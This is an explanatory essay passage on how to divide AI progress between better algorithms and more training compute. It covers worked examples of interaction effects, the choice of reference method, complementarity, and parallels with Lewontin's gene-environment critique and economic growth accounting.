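When a method's benefit grows with compute, a smaller developer that copies it from a leading company gets only part of that benefit. Suppose the gain from a method grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would then get about a sixth of the leader's gain, and the gap in effective compute would be about 600-fold instead of 100-fold. A chip restriction that held a developer at that level would deprive it of most of the method's value as well as the compute.

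Compute-independent methods are more accessible because a developer can discover and test them in small, cheap runs. But as Sanderson and colleagues point out, a large company can run far more of these experiments and automate the search, so it may also find more compute-independent methods. Smaller developers do better when they try to match existing capabilities. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress and companies' own techniques matter more away from the frontier than at it.

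## Whether a single correct division exists

When a method's benefit grows with compute, part of the improvement requires both the method and the larger training run. Anyone who divides all progress between algorithms and compute has to assign that part to one of them or split it by convention. Published estimates differ partly because researchers have made this choice differently, often without saying so.

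### A worked example

Suppose an old method scores log₁₀(C) − 18 on some test when a developer trains it with C FLOP, and a new method scores 1.5 times as much. A developer switches to the new method and also raises training compute from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP. These invented numbers give four possible scores:

| | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 2 | 6 |
| New method | 3 | 9 |

The score rises by 7 points, from 2 to 9. If compute grows first, it adds 4 points and the method then adds 3. If the method changes first, it adds 1 point and compute then adds 6. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives compute 5 points and the method 2.

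More compute alone would have added 4 points, and the new method alone would have added 1. Together they added 7, so 2 of those points appear only when the developer has both. Statisticians call this an interaction. Those 2 points can't be credited to either cause alone, because a developer who gave up either one would lose them. The Shapley value splits them equally between the two causes, which is fair but is a convention, not a measurement.

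Someone who wants to know what would have happened without the extra compute or the new method doesn't need to divide the improvement between them. Without the extra compute, the score would have been 3, a loss of 6 points. Without the new method, it would have been 6, a loss of 3 points. The two losses add up to 9 points, more than the whole improvement, because each includes the interaction between compute and method, so shares that add up to 100% can't represent both losses.

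The compute-equivalent gain also has more than one value here. At 10²⁰ FLOP the new method scores 3, which would take the old method 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is tenfold. At 10²⁴ FLOP the new method scores 9, which would take the old method 10²⁷ FLOP, so the gain is 1,000-fold.

Measuring the score on a different scale can remove the interaction. In this example, extra compute triples the score with either method, and the new method raises it by 50% at either level of compute. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add up, so compute gets 73% of the credit whichever change comes first. But changing the scale can't affect the compute-equivalent gain, which compares how much compute each method needs to reach the same score. That gain would still be 10 times at one end and 1,000 times at the other.

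### The choice of reference algorithm

In the example, effective compute measured against the old method grows from 10²⁰ to 10²⁷ FLOP, or seven orders of magnitude. Actual compute supplies four of them, or 57%. The new method could equally serve as the reference. It would need only about 10^19.3 FLOP to reach the starting score of 2, so effective compute grows by 4.7 orders of magnitude and actual compute supplies 86%. Measuring against the old method therefore gives compute the same share as changing compute first (4/7), and measuring against the new method gives it the same share as changing the method first (6/7).

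The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small models produce a similar discrepancy. Suppose a developer goes from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP to a modern Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. The better method accounts for about 41% of the growth in effective compute if the LSTM is the reference, but about 18% if the Transformer is. Both figures rely on extrapolating the curves far beyond the experiments.

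Rates of progress depend even more on the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows every year at the historical rate, so no new algorithms are introduced after the first year. The compute-equivalent gain of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, or 19-fold over six years. Their gain over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2 times, so algorithmic progress by that measure is 0% a year.

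A fast rate measured against an old method therefore does not guarantee progress over current ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured gain could keep growing indefinitely without giving developers anything they did not already have. The LSTM is a reasonable reference for measuring how much the switch to Transformers was eventually worth, but forecasts of what next year's research will add to today's models should use today's methods as the reference.

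### Substitutes or complements

The interaction would matter less if compute and better methods were good substitutes, so that more of one could always make up for less of the other. If they are complements, the scarcer one limits performance. Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their vision study that they are substitutes, but Erdil has said that this assumption does not come from the data. He expected some complementarity, probably noticeable only when one is far ahead of the other.

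His reasoning uses the same kind of formula that Forethought applied to research labour and research compute. Here the inputs are training compute C and the efficiency of methods A, in units that make them equal when both have kept to their usual pace. With ρ near zero, they are substitutes and their combined effect is the square root of C × A. With ρ = −1, they are complements and it is 2CA/(C + A). The two versions are almost impossible to tell apart unless C and A are very different:

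| C | A | ρ near 0 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 19.8 |

Developers raise compute and adopt better methods together, so nearly all published models resemble the first two rows. Noise in test results easily hides a 6% difference, and models from the same year vary too little to show how compute and methods change each other's effects. Erdil therefore warned against using the study's formula to predict the performance of models that combine compute and methods in unusual ways, such as very modern methods with very little compute.

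A reader of the study suggested a direct test of whether methods and compute are substitutes or complements. It involves training three models: one with 2022 methods and some amount of compute, a second with 2021 methods and k times as much compute, and a third with 2020 methods and k² times as much. If methods and compute are substitutes and methods improve steadily, the second model can't beat both of the others. If it does beat both for some value of k, methods and compute are complements.

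Even this test could mislead, because methods designed for large models often do worse than older methods in small models, and few developers have tried to fix that. According to Erdil, this lack of effort could make compute look more necessary than it is.

Researchers would also need new experiments to check whether the gain is constant, as Ho and colleagues assume in their common scale for benchmarks. These experiments would measure the gain in capability at several fixed levels of compute, from small to very large.

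*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme form of complementarity. In the usual model, capability is proportional to training compute T multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. In the extreme model, better algorithms help only while T is larger than A, so capability can never exceed T². Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both models. Raising A again to 1,000 increases it to 100,000 in the usual model but leaves it at 10,000 in the extreme one. If compute has always stayed ahead of algorithms, the two models fit history equally well. But if compute were fixed, better algorithms would keep increasing capability in the usual model and eventually stop helping in the extreme one.

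The paper treats Gundlach and colleagues' results as conclusive evidence against the usual model, which is too strong for results that depend on such a long extrapolation. It also suggests another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, the complementarity in past data partly reflects what researchers chose to work on and could weaken if their priorities changed.

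### Methods that make large runs possible

Some innovations save few or no operations but let developers use more compute. As models and clusters grow, parameter updates may become uncontrollably large or shrink to almost nothing, chips run out of memory, and communication between chips slows training. A method that prevents these problems can be essential to a large run without reducing the compute needed for a small one.

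Gundlach and colleagues list several kinds of algorithmic improvement. Newer forms of normalisation and better learning-rate schedules make training more stable, and FlashAttention saves time and energy. Pipeline parallelism places different layers of a model on different chips, and tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a layer among several chips. Developers need parallelism of this kind to train models too large for a single chip.

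The usual division attributes no progress to these methods. Suppose an old training procedure and a new one both score log₁₀(C) − 18, but the old one fails in any run above 10²² FLOP. A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could reach a score of only 4 with the old procedure, leaving most of the compute unused, but could reach 6 with the new one. The new procedure's compute-equivalent gain is 1 wherever both procedures work and undefined above 10²² FLOP. A study of finished models would therefore attribute the whole rise from 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 6 at 10²⁴ FLOP to compute, even though half of that rise required the new procedure.

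Measurements in small models can also understate the gain from an optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold saving from AdamW in small models, but they also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent using batches of more than 128 passages. Large batches help a developer keep thousands of chips busy at once, so AdamW's advantage could be much greater in a frontier run.

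The comparison with LSTMs has a related problem, because it measures operations rather than time. LSTMs make poor use of parallel chips, so a training run large enough to match a 2023 Transformer might take impractically long.

Nobody has measured how much of the growth in training compute depended on such methods, so the share that published divisions assign to compute includes an unknown contribution from engineering. Other methods make a model more useful without making pre-training more efficient, such as training it to follow instructions or, in constitutional AI, a set of written principles. Gundlach and colleagues suggest describing progress along several dimensions, including stability, capability and running cost, instead of with a single multiplier.

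### Lewontin on genes and environment

Biologists have had a similar argument about how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be a senseless way to divide the credit between them.

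Geneticists avoided the problem by using the analysis of variance to calculate how much of the variation in a population goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in that population. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when the environment changes, as some inherited disorders of metabolism do. Holding the environment constant can even increase the total variation if genetic differences matter more in the chosen environment.

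He prefers to study the norm of reaction, a curve that shows how the trait of one genetic type changes with the environment. He reproduces fruit-fly data in which many of the curves for larval survival at different temperatures cross, so no single ranking of the types holds at every temperature. A scaling curve is the equivalent for a training method, with compute in place of temperature. Scaling curves can cross too, as those for LSTMs and Transformers did in speech recognition.

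Lewontin accepted one exception, for parallel curves. If the difference between two genetic types is the same in every environment, the division holds for any population. This corresponds to the constant shift, in which a method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. He rejected the defence that parallel curves are a good first approximation, because such an approximation is reliable only near the conditions in which researchers made it. The same objection applies when forecasters use estimates from runs of 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

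Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the difference between statistical effects and factors that researchers can measure. In AI, compute is a measurable factor, but the observational studies estimate the contribution of "algorithms" only as an effect of publication date, which stands in for hundreds of separate changes.

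AI developers can train the same recipe with ten different amounts of compute, although the cost of large runs is the main obstacle. Human geneticists cannot run the equivalent experiment of raising the same person in ten environments. Lewontin's conclusion that his colleagues should end the "endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities" is therefore too harsh for AI.

### Nelson and Abramovitz on economic growth

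Growth accounting in economics is the closest equivalent to dividing AI progress between algorithms and compute. Economists multiply the growth of labour and capital by each one's share of national income and subtract the results from the growth of output. They call the remainder total factor productivity and often treat it as technological progress. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models likewise measures algorithmic progress as a remainder.

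The remainder includes whatever the other terms miss. In the 1950s Moses Abramovitz calculated that labour and capital explained only 10% of the growth in American output per person over about eight decades. He called the other 90% "some sort of measure of ignorance", because it also contained education, economies of scale and much else.

The standard method assumes that technological progress is neutral, meaning that it raises the productivity of labour and capital in the same proportion. Abramovitz (1993), in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, shows how the method can mislead when progress is not neutral. By the usual calculation, growth in capital per worker supplied 52% of the growth in American labour productivity between 1800 and 1855, 66% between 1855 and 1890, and 31% between 1890 and 1927, which makes technology's contribution seem small for most of the nineteenth century. But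 Abramovitz and Paul David argued that the new technology of that period required much more physical capital, so its benefits were counted as a contribution from capital.

A study may also credit compute with the benefits of a method that works only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues make the opposite error when they measure the Transformer's gain at 2023 levels of compute, because they credit it with a benefit that developers could not have had without larger runs.

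The economist Richard Nelson criticised growth accounting for decades. In 1964, according to Abramovitz, he warned against treating the contributions to productivity as independent of how fast capital grows. His 1973 article, *Recent Exercises in Growth Accounting*, was subtitled "New Understanding or Dead End?". He developed the argument in a 1981 essay, summarised in *Technology and Growth*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his collected work. If technology, capital and education are complements, growth in one makes the others more productive, so dividing the credit among them makes little sense. For example, new machines bring new technology into a factory, and educated workers help to spread it.

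The objection is strongest for large changes, but it doesn't make the accounts useless. Nelson (1994) says in *An Agenda for Formal Growth Theory* that research of this kind up to the early 1970s greatly improved economists' understanding of growth. By then, though, further studies along the same lines were adding little.

A dispute in the 1990s over East Asia's growth shows how much can depend on interpretation. The economist Alwyn Young calculated that Singapore's output grew by 8.7% a year between 1966 and 1990, with capital contributing 5.6 percentage points, labour 2.9 and productivity only 0.2, according to a review by Felipe and McCombie (2023), *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*. Paul Krugman concluded that such growth came mainly from accumulating capital and would run into diminishing returns. Nelson and Pack (1999), in *The Asian Miracle and Modern Growth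 Theory*, replied that learning to use the new capital productively was critical to these countries' success, and that estimates which neglect this learning may be wrong. Felipe and McCombie doubt that the calculations can explain East Asia's growth at all.

Other economists have tried to improve the accounts instead of abandoning them. Hulten (2009) describes how growth accounting developed from a simple division into a fuller account in which capital and productivity affect each other. Feder (2025), in *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change*, proposes a method for estimating complementarity separately and applies it to 32 countries. AI researchers could also estimate complementarity separately when they have results for all four combinations of old and new methods with low and high compute. In the worked example, they would report 4 points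 for compute, 1 for the method and another 2 for using both together.

### When the division works

The division between algorithms and compute is exact if every method produces a constant shift, because the shares are the same whichever change comes first and whichever method serves as the reference. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, improvements to the Transformer since 2017 come fairly close to producing constant shifts, so the log-scale shares are a good summary for changes of that kind.

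The division is also approximately right for small steps. If the developer in the worked example had made the change in ten equal steps, raising compute and improving the method a little each time, the interactions within the steps would have totaled 0.2 points instead of 2. With a hundred steps, the total would have been 0.02. In practice, steps can be small. At the historical growth rate of compute, even the Transformer's gain over the LSTM changes by only about 15% in three months.

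Adding up many small steps gives a definite answer for one history. If the method improves steadily alongside compute, it gets 2 of the 7 points, the same as its Shapley value. It gets 1 point if it arrives all at once before compute grows, and 3 if it arrives after compute has grown. The total for a decade depends on when each method arrived, and it may not apply to a future in which compute stops growing.

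Over longer periods the division still has a definite meaning if researchers state four choices:

- The reference is the method against which they measure the gain.
- The scale is the amount of compute, or the level of performance, at which they measure it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law implies for ten years. At the compute of 2023, their estimate is 3,360-fold.
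- The measure is what they count and the test they use, such as operations or seconds needed to reach a given loss or benchmark score.
- The counterfactual is the alternative they compare with what happened. Holding the size of final training runs fixed, for example, is different from also limiting the compute for experiments.

The main estimates differ on all four:

| Case | Reference | Scale | Measure | Counterfactual | Result |
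|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy | AlexNet, 2012 | 6 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | Operations to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy | Newer designs trained only until they match AlexNet | 44 times in 7 years |
| Formula for ImageNet results | Methods of an earlier year | Same gain assumed at every scale | Operations for a given top-1 accuracy | Earlier methods with more compute | 2.5 times a year |
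| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Methods of an earlier year | Same gain assumed at every scale | Operations for a given loss on three text collections | Earlier methods with more compute | About 3 times a year |
| LSTM to Transformer | An LSTM design available in 2012 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, extrapolated | Operations for a given loss on web text | LSTMs trained with far more compute than anyone has used | 3,360 times by 2023 |
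| Old and new recipes and data | GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, 2019 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | Operations for a given score on ten benchmarks | Newer data or a newer recipe, changed separately | 12.0 times for data and 3.7 for recipes in 6 years |
| NanoGPT speedrun | A 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2 | About 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the start | Time to reach a loss of 3.28 | The original recipe on the same chips | 31 times in 22 months |
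| Least compute for each score | Earlier models with the same score | Varies with the score | Operations for a given score on a ten-benchmark index | A later developer matching an existing capability | 16 times a year (median) |
| Common scale for benchmarks | Earlier leading models | Same gain assumed at every scale | Operations for a given capability on 38 combined benchmarks | Earlier methods with more compute, judged from three Meta model families | 6 times a year |
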